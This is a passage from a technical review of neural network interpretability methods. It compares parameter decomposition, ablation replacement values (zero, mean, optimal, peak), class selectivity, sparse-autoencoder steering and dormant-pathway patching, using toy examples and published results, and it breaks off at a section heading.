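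A harder model computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and two others spread a similar task over two or three layers. In each, SPD split the weights leading into the neurons into one subcomponent per function. The results for the weights leading out are less convincing as validation, because Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure beforehand whether those weights should form a single block, as SPD treated them, or a separate part for each function, as the earlier method had found. Results on the multi-layer models also varied with the random starting point.

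In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model of induction (copying a pattern from earlier in a text) and applied the method to GPT-2 small.

VPD is the first of these methods to decompose a full language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each token. The following table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

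| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Randomly masked according to importance | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

About 2% of the subcomponents in use are therefore enough to get fairly close to the original loss. But restoring the subcomponents with a predicted importance of zero lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, so they matter as a group.

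The importance function also brings back the need for a threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick, from a set of texts, the one on which a subcomponent was not important. The model did much better when they counted only importance values above 0.1, which suggests that many of the lower values were noise. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 increased the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

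### How strong should the adversary be?

The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but fails against a strong one. After 20 steps of search for damaging masks, the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 (zero would mean identical predictions). It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output completely.

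This may be partly due to how the adversary chooses what to remove. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half typically shifts the output by about 0.5, because most of the contributions cancel. An adversary that removes only those pushing upwards shifts it by 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. This larger shift comes from adding up thousands of small, incidental effects in the same direction, not from a hidden mechanism.

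Bushnaq and colleagues restrained the adversary in this evaluation by making it use the same settings for a whole batch of texts, so that it couldn't fit the noise in each text separately. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform on inputs they care about. That is reasonable for editing a model, though it makes "in use" depend partly on what the researcher plans to do.

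### Large effects shrink on new inputs

Choosing inputs for their large effects exaggerates how much a unit usually matters. Suppose the effect of patching a unit is normally distributed across inputs, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Among 1,000 inputs, the ten largest effects average about 0.37. If a second unit had the same standard deviation but a mean effect of zero, its ten largest effects would still average about 0.27. A researcher who saw only those ten inputs could easily conclude that the second unit matters.

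Patching the top inputs, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, corrects errors in the gradient estimates but leaves this bias in place, because the inputs are still the extreme ones. To address it, the researcher needs to work out what the top inputs have in common, collect new inputs with that property, and measure the effect again. Suppose the top ten are all legal contracts. If the effect averages 0.35 on new contracts, the search has found a real pattern, but if it falls back to 0.1, the search only picked out the extremes. Running the same search for control units shows how large an effect selection alone can produce.

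Arora and colleagues follow part of this advice. They select neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and score the resulting circuit on 40 others. But those 40 pairs come from the same templates, so the score may not hold for other kinds of sentence.

A search for large effects also doesn't show how common they are. To fix this, the researcher can start from a random sample, compute the gradient estimate on all of it, and patch some inputs with low estimates as well as those with high ones. The overall average is then found by weighting each group's average by its share of the sample, as with bands of activation strength. Patching low-ranked inputs is also the only way to find those with large effects whose gradient estimates were low because a ReLU or gate was closed.

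### The cost of searching by effect

Reading activations takes one run per input and covers every unit. A gradient estimate adds a backward pass and usually a second run, and the full version of AtP* adds at most one backward pass per layer. This extra computation is modest because the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of units.

Parameter decomposition takes far more compute. Going by its published dimensions, VPD's importance function has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it was trained to explain. Training it also requires running the masked model repeatedly, including during the adversary's search. The researchers wrote in their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but they have yet to show this on a large model, and the paper lists a better adversary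 and a better importance function as changes that would help.

The extra computation is easiest to justify where activation is a poor guide to causal effect, because where the two agree closely, a researcher can find nearly the same inputs by reading activations.

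## Whether activation predicts causal effect

Reading activations takes the least compute of any way to choose inputs for an ablation test, but it only works if activation predicts causal effect. The evidence differs for three versions of this claim: that active units matter more than inactive ones on the same input, that a unit matters more on inputs where it is more active, and that units which respond selectively, for example to one class of image, matter more to the network overall.

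### Activation and sensitivity

Zero ablation builds in a link between activation and effect. When a researcher lowers a unit's activation from a(x) to 0, the output changes by

effect(x) = −a(x) × s(x)

where the sensitivity s(x) is the average gradient of the output along the way from a(x) to 0. Activation is one of the two factors, so it will usually correlate with the size of the effect. How well it predicts the effect depends on how much the sensitivity varies.

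Sensitivity can vary a lot even between inputs that produce the same activation. In the version of the toy network that also receives requests for poems, the known-name signal k is equally active for a question about a known person and a request for a poem about that person. When the input is the question, removing k lowers y by 3, so the sensitivity is 3. When the input is the poem request, removing k changes nothing, so the sensitivity is 0.

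Averaging over inputs adds a further complication:

average effect = −(mean activation × mean sensitivity) − covariance of activation and sensitivity

Guo and colleagues derive this split for sparse features, using the gradient at the feature's actual activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.5 on 1% of inputs, and both are zero on the rest. The mean activation is 0.1 and the mean sensitivity is 0.005, so their product is 0.0005. The average effect is 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.05 in size, a hundred times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the covariance. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of the means for a substantial share of the features they ablated. A high average activation is therefore a poor guide to the average effect of a rarely active unit.

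Replacing a unit's activation a(x) with v instead of 0 changes it by v − a(x). If the activation lies between 0 and v, this change is largest on inputs where the unit is inactive, so evidence from zero ablation doesn't apply to experiments that switch units on.

### Active and inactive units on the same input

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* measures the link between activation and effect for sparse features in Pythia-410M, a small language model. The experiment zeroed one active feature at a time, in 303 combinations of feature and text, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. The Spearman correlation between activation and effect, which compares the order of two rankings, was 0.896. A prediction that also used the model's sensitivity reached 0.997. It estimates the divergence as

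½ × a² × dᵀGd

where a is the feature's activation, d is its direction, and G is a matrix that records how strongly the predictions respond to small movements in each direction. The activation is squared, which helps explain why it predicts the effect so well by itself.

All 303 ablations removed features that were active. Adding thousands of inactive features would have raised the correlation without adding evidence, because each has zero activation and zero effect. The result also comes from one layer of one model, and the KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, whether or not it affects the behaviour a researcher is studying.

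Features with similar activations can have very different effects on a particular output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares each single-word feature with control features of similar activation at the same positions. It summarises the comparison with a rank correlation that is 0 if neither kind tends to do more damage and 1 if the single-word feature always does. In two sets of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for the quarter of features with the weakest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 for the quarter with the strongest. The gap grew with activation, but activation alone could not explain it. The comparison favours the single-word features because it measures damage to the score of the word they respond to, and the controls might have done as much damage to the scores of other words.

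### Which inactive attention heads are safe to remove

For attention heads, the answer depends on what "inactive" means. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested six definitions:

| Score | The head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| First-token weight | it gives most of its attention to the first token |
| Attention entropy | it concentrates its attention on a few tokens |
| First-token value | the first token's value vector is short |
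| Average value | its value vectors are short on average |
| Last-token output | its output vector at the last token is short |
| Average output | its output vectors are short on average |

Each score also has a version that divides by the average for the head's layer, which makes 12 scores in total. This matters because typical lengths vary between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 can come from the head with the longest vectors in the first layer or the head with the shortest vectors in the last layer.

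The definitions identify different heads as inactive. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each threshold so that about 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B counted as inactive, no two scores had an overlap above 0.58, where 1 means identical sets. The share of heads counted as inactive depends on where the researcher sets the threshold, so it is not very informative by itself. A more useful figure is how many heads the researcher can zero before accuracy on MMLU falls by more than 1%. The table gives this figure for three of the 14 models and the overall average.

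| Model | First-token weight | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best predictor of whether removing the head was harmless. It ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. This makes sense because zeroing a head subtracts that output, so its length measures the size of the edit. Attention weights are a less direct measure because they don't include the value vectors.

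The table is somewhat unfair to first-token weight, because it compares one score with the best of 11, chosen separately for each model on the same benchmark. But the threshold for output length also varied less across datasets. Classifying 15% of heads in an OLMo-2 model as inactive required a first-token weight threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The corresponding thresholds for relative output length were 0.457 and 0.435.

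These results support using output length to find heads that contribute little on a given input. They are weaker evidence about which heads a researcher could remove permanently, because the experiment used a new set of heads on every run. A head that is inactive on one question may be important on the next, like the Llama 2 head that matters for code but not for prose.

### One unit across many inputs

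To find out whether a unit matters most where it is most active, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, zero-ablated every channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. A channel is a set of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in an image. For each channel, they ran the network on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and calculated the channel's impact on each image:

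impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

The accuracy term is 1 if only the full network classifies the image correctly, −1 if only the ablated network does, and 0 otherwise. This value is divided by the number of images the full network classifies correctly. The loss term is the full network's loss on the image minus the ablated network's, divided by the full network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helped.

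Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's activation and calculated what share of the channel's total impact, ignoring signs, came from the highest-ranked images. The table gives these shares averaged over channels. The last column is a calculation for comparison, explained below.

| Most activating images | First layer | Last stage | All channels | If impact were proportional to activation |
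|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 0.27% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 1.4% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 9.8% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 33% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 85% |

Across the whole network, an image in the top 15 has on average 8.6 times the impact of a typical image (0.258% / 0.03%), and an image in the top half has 3.4 times the impact of one in the bottom half. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a channel's impact is spread quite evenly over all inputs, which is too strong for the network as a whole but fairly describes the first layer, where the top half of the images carries 55% of the impact.

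The top images carry a small share of the total mainly because there are so few of them. Suppose that a channel's activations follow an exponential distribution, in which high values become steadily rarer, and that impact is exactly proportional to activation. The top fraction β of images then carries a share of

β × (1 + ln(1/β))

which gives the last column of the table. Activation predicts impact perfectly in this example, yet the top 15 images carry only 0.27% of the total, almost the same as in ResNet-50. Real channels need not follow this distribution, but the example shows that such small shares are compatible with activation being an excellent guide to where a unit matters.

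The experiment is better evidence against its main target, the practice of describing a channel from the images that activate it most. One popular method of naming channels uses only the top 15 images, and another uses the top 100. In Oikarinen and Weng's example, a channel responds to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones. They propose instead to describe a channel as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

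The measurement adds up the size of each image's impact and ignores its sign, which affects what it can show about the less activating images. Small fluctuations add to the total even if they cancel out in the network's average performance. Suppose the network classifies 38,000 images correctly and has a total loss of 50,000. If ablation makes 30 of those answers wrong, the accuracy term contributes 30 / 38,000 / 2, or about 0.0004. If ablation also shifts the loss by 0.01 on 40,000 other images, half of them upwards and half downwards, the shifts leave the average loss unchanged but contribute 40,000 × 0.01 / 50,000 / 2 = 0.004, about ten times as much as the accuracy term.

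The ranking also uses the channel's mean activation over the image. In the last stage of ResNet-50, each channel has 49 positions. If the activation is 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, the mean is 0.20, so the image ranks below one where the activation is 0.3 everywhere. Some of the impact outside the top images may therefore come from strong activity in a small area. The problem is greater in the first layer, which has many more positions, and this might partly explain why impact is spread so evenly there.

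Zero ablating an inactive channel has no impact, so the 22.5% of impact in the bottom half of the ranking must come from images where the channel was at least weakly active somewhere. This is evidence that weak activity matters, but it cannot show whether a channel also conveys information by being inactive.

### Selective units and the network as a whole

Researchers used to study this question mainly through class selectivity, meaning how strongly a unit prefers one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

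selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. A unit that is active on only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues zeroed each unit in turn and measured the rise in loss on test images. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance and that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

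However, averaging damage over all classes can hide the effect of removing a selective unit. If a unit matters for only one of 1,000 classes and its removal makes the network fail on every image of that class, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy but found significant damage to a subset of classes. Even so, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reported that the correlation between selectivity and the largest accuracy drop for any one class had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

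In a different reply (*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, 2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger ranked neurons by selectivity and removed more and more of them. Across the whole network, selectivity again predicted the damage poorly, but within a single layer of ReLU neurons, removing the more selective ones did more damage. Their selectivity measure used only whether each neuron was on or off for an image, and finer distinctions made little difference.

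Such a reversal can occur because layers differ. Suppose an early layer has two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 5 and 7 points, respectively. A later layer has two units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units, selectivity is negatively correlated with the drop in accuracy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

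The paradox cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 network, and later layers showed no relationship. The rest of the disagreement may come from whether neurons were removed one at a time or in groups, or from the kinds of network tested.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that selectivity predicts damage better when combined with activation. They sorted the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups, by selectivity for a class and by average activation, and ablated one group at a time. In all four networks, ablating the group that was both most selective and most active lowered the correct class's ranking the most. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, removing this group from one layer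 lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places for bookcases, but never by more than 60 for juncos, a kind of bird. Ablating other selective groups often did little damage. The formula for zero ablation would suggest this result, because a selective but weakly active unit contributes little for zero ablation to remove.

Ablation also leaves open whether networks need selective units at all because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested this need by adjusting the training objective to control how much selectivity a network learns. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests that selectivity matters most in the first stages of training.

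### Features that detect and features that steer

Earlier layers determine when a sparse feature is active, while the feature's direction and the later layers determine what it does. A feature that detects a concept may therefore not produce it. Researchers often assume that it will when they look for features that are active when a concept is present and then use them to steer the model.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores. Both use the words that the feature's direction would make more likely if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model generates when a researcher intervenes on the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with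 high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The tests covered only Google's Gemma 2 models, and the output score has an advantage because it already comes from an intervention. The weakness of the input score is more informative, since many researchers choose features in much the same way.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. One reason may be that autoencoders often split a concept among several features. A feature that ranks lower can steer about as well if its direction resembles that of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour from the model's activations.

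Guo and colleagues explain why activation data from ordinary inputs cannot, in general, determine whether a unit affects the output. Suppose two units have the same activation on every input, but the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first does nothing. Any score computed from activations and outputs is therefore the same for both. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that data from natural inputs cannot determine how the output would respond to a change in a direction that those inputs never vary. A gradient does provide that information, and computing it takes one backward pass per input.

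Guo and colleagues tested the difference on sparse features from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums. They predicted how each ablation would change the probability of the correct answer, both from the gradient and from a linear fit of that probability to the feature's score at the last token. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the linear fit. The linear fit did worse than chance partly because it predicted no change for any feature that was inactive at the last token, and they counted those predictions as wrong.

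The gradient was also better for choosing features. In 28 comparisons among features that an activation-based method had already selected, the gradient estimate ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times. The activation-based score did so 3 times and the size of the linear fit's coefficient once. These tests used steering strengths up to each feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the gradient estimates were off by more than half for most features.

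Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features and ablated each set on new prompts. In three of the four models, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the sets chosen by activation had the larger effect on average.

### Features active on other words

In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, between 29% and 37% of the selected features had an appreciable estimated effect even though the linear fit, which used only the last token, predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features were active only earlier in the prompt, and later layers carried their influence forward.

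*DifFRACT* reports a similar case in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers used an attribution graph to choose two sets of five features. The "concept" features were active on the words "baseball bat". The "context" features were inactive on those words but had the most influence on the main concept feature. On other text, the context features responded to words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove".

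The researchers suppressed each set by multiplying its activations by −15, then generated images from 16 prompts with three random starting points per prompt. Annotators labelled the 48 images for each intervention without knowing which intervention produced them.

| Features suppressed | Object kept its shape but lost its identity | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
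| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the concept features could turn the bat into a ball, while suppressing the context features left a plain wooden stick. With both sets suppressed, only one of the 48 images showed a recognisable object. A search for features active on "baseball bat" would have found the concept features but missed the context features, which did more to make the object look like a baseball bat.

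Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so the context features must have been active on other tokens of the prompt. Multiplying by −15 is much stronger than ablation, because it reverses a feature's contribution and makes it 15 times as large. The experiment shows that the two sets influence different aspects of the image, but not how much setting either group of features to zero would change the image.

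A second experiment compared ways of choosing a fixed number of features to suppress. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three companion features, and varied how they chose those three. They tested each choice on 240 images from eight prompts.

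| How the companions were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No companions | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Highest activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest difference in activation from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing the most active features helped only a little. Choosing features that are often active with the red feature did almost as well as the graph at producing the requested colour, and the difference of 5.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. However, building one graph took up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, whereas counting how often features are active together takes only ordinary runs of the model.

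## What switching on a silent unit shows

A unit's activation helps a researcher predict what removing the unit will do, but it gives little information about what an inactive unit would do if it were active. To learn that, the researcher has to switch the unit on. Many ablations do this unintentionally, because any replacement value other than zero activates an inactive ReLU neuron or sparse feature. The resulting change in output may come from a mechanism the network uses on ordinary inputs, or it may exist only because of the intervention.

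### Mean ablation in the toy network

In the toy network, the decline unit D is 1 on the 10% of questions with unknown names and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.1. Mean ablation sets D to 0.1 on every question, which makes y = 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7.

| Input | Share of inputs | Original D | Original y | y with D at 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unknown name | 10% | 1 | −2 | 0.7 | +2.7 |

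The average change is 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0, even though D determines whether the network answers. The average absolute change is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.54.

The zero is not a coincidence. Suppose that the output is linear in a unit with activation a(x), so that

y = c(x) + b × a(x)

where c(x) collects everything else and b is the same on every input. Replacing a(x) with its mean μ changes y by b × (μ − a(x)). The average of a(x) is μ, so the average change is b × (μ − μ) = 0, however large b is. The values that resample ablation puts in also average μ, which is why its average effect on D was zero in the earlier example. If b varies between inputs, the average change is minus the covariance of b and the activation, which can differ from zero.

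The change of −0.3 on known names also needs careful interpretation, because D is never 0.1 on any real question. The change is exactly a tenth of D's effect at its natural value of 1 only because the toy network is linear in D. In a network where weak signals don't affect later layers, a tenth of the usual activation might have no effect.

### The least harmful replacement

The next table compares four replacement values for D over all questions.

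| Replacement for D | Average change in y | Average absolute change | Average squared change | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Mean (0.1) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 10% |
| D from a random question | 0 | 0.54 | 1.62 | 18% |
| 1 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 90% |

For optimal ablation, Li and Janson choose the constant that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones. The best constant depends on the loss. In the toy network, it is 0.1 for squared changes and 0 for absolute changes. In real models, they start from the unit's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

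They prove that the optimal constant never gives a larger average loss than any other replacement that doesn't depend on the input, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation. Resample ablation puts in values at random, so its loss is an average of the losses for those values, and that average can't be lower than the loss for the best constant. In the table, the squared change for a random draw is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 1.62, a weighted average of the rows for 0 and 1. The proof doesn't cover activation patching between matched prompts, where the replacement depends on the input.

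The methods that the proof covers all delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimal level to spoofing.

This excess was large for the attention heads and MLP layers (the layers of neurons between attention layers) of GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, zero ablation gave about nine times the loss of optimal ablation, resample ablation between five and six times, and mean ablation three times. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with the ranking from matched prompts was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

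In their conference slides, Li and Janson argue that most of the loss comes from spoofing, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Their evidence is that patching from a matched prompt removes less information than optimal ablation but still gives a higher loss. For the median single component, the optimal loss was 88.9% of the loss from matched prompts, so the excess was only about 11%. When they kept 1,000 connections and ablated the others, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best circuit under matched prompts, and the difference grew for smaller circuits. Spoofing may also account for some of the remaining loss, but this comparison can't show how much.

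The replacement value can also change where a mechanism seems to be. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, and restored the output of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they used random noise to remove the subject, restoring the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. An optimal constant located the effect much more sharply, with the best group recovering 42.6% and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovering 1.7% on average.

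Optimal ablation is less useful for learning whether a unit's silence matters. It sets the unit to the least harmful value, the opposite of an adversarial ablation, and that value is often close to zero for a unit that is usually off. With absolute changes, optimal ablation of D is the same as zero ablation and has no effect on known names. It measures how well the network could do without information from D, but not what D would do if it came on.

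### The most common value

Another candidate for a neutral value is a unit's most common activation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose that each neuron has a default activation and departs from it when the input contains something the neuron responds to. On this view, replacing the neuron's activation with a value far from the default would add noise as well as remove information. Their method, peak ablation, sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement value.

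They tested this on the individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, treating each number as a neuron. Most of these neurons are centred on zero. They chose neurons to ablate at random, and the table shows the accuracy of three models with half of the neurons ablated. The resampling row gives the result for the best version of resampling they tried.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B (next token) | RoBERTa Large (hidden token) | ViT Base (images) |
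|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did slightly better in the two language models, but peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly in the image model. In RoBERTa, peak ablation did worse than both mean and zero ablation when 90% of the neurons were ablated. Resampling looks poor partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, model-generated text or random pixels rather than ordinary test inputs.

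The peak has an advantage over the mean when a neuron has two common values, because the mean can fall between them at a value the neuron rarely takes. But for most ReLU neurons and sparse features, the most common value is zero, so peak ablation is the same as zero ablation.

### When zero and the mean disagree

A small informal experiment from 2026 shows how much the choice between zero and mean ablation can matter for a single sparse feature. A researcher working alone trained an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and picked a feature that was active when a token appeared for the second time. The researcher then ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time and measured the feature's activation on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token. Zeroing head 3 reduced the activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drove the feature. Mean ablation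 of the same head raised the activation by 7%, and mean ablation of any single head changed it by at most about 14%.

The researcher cautioned that these effect sizes came from one run on one layer of one model, with artificial text and a single autoencoder width. The researcher did not test resample ablation. The small effects of mean ablation could mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that other heads take over when one loses its signal.

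The researcher blamed zero ablation, arguing that the model had never seen a head's output at exactly zero. But if a head adds the same vector on every input, zero ablation removes that vector and mean ablation leaves it in place, so the 57% fall may be a real effect of losing it. The mean also came from the test sequences, which all contained a repeat, so it could have preserved a signal that a repeat was present. Using a mean over ordinary text would better test whether head 3 provides that signal.

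The same uncertainty affects larger experiments. In the study of reasoning heads described in the first section, Park and colleagues also zeroed a small group of heads linked to trivia questions. This reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on all four benchmarks to zero, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 40.0 to 50.0. The smaller model may have failed because every task needs these heads, or because zeroing them gave later layers inputs they could not handle. Mean ablation of the same heads would help distinguish these explanations.

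### Patching through a dormant pathway

A patch can be unrealistic even when it uses real activations. Researchers often patch a direction, a fixed weighted combination of a layer's units, because models can spread a concept over many neurons. A direction can combine a unit that varies without affecting the output with another that never varies but would affect the output if it did.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

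h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ is connected to the output but is zero on every input. Only h₃ transmits information from the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on h₁ and h₂ is zero on both inputs. Patching along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally raises both by 2. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this patch produces it by switching on h₂, which no input switches on.

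Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on prompts with two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. The direction was meant to represent the order of the names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in logits, and how often the model switched to the other name.

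| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction connected to the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

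In the MLP layer, patching the direction had a large effect, although patching all the neurons together slightly strengthened the original preference. Most of the effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect on the layer's output, was removed. The layer's output weights turn 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected in this way. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the connected part of the direction worked almost as well as the whole direction.

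### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that ordinary activations vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. They regard the effects as facts about how networks represent information, which interpretability methods should be able to find.

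They apply the test to h₃, the unit that really carries the signal in the copying network. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

This result depends on using the vector at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally involves rescaling it to length 1 first, which makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction's connected part is the same after rescaling. The toy network is therefore a poor test of the method for detecting dormant pathways, though it illustrates one well.

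The reply makes a stronger point about the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that it failed to find any relevant structure. They note that a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the preference for that name. That is true, but the original odds were much higher, averaging about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the preference would lower such odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial shift even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

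Part of the dispute is about what a successful patch shows. It shows that the network can produce the behaviour through the patched direction, but a researcher needs further evidence to show that the network normally produces it that way.

Whether a unit counts as dormant also depends on the inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a set of directions dormant if patching in values from the test distribution has almost no effect but patching in some other value has a large effect. D fits this definition on a test set with only known names, because D is 0 on every input but setting it to 1 makes the network decline. Adding unknown names to the test set shows that D is part of the ordinary mechanism. In the copying network, no additional inputs would show this for h₂.

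### Learned patches that outdo the whole state

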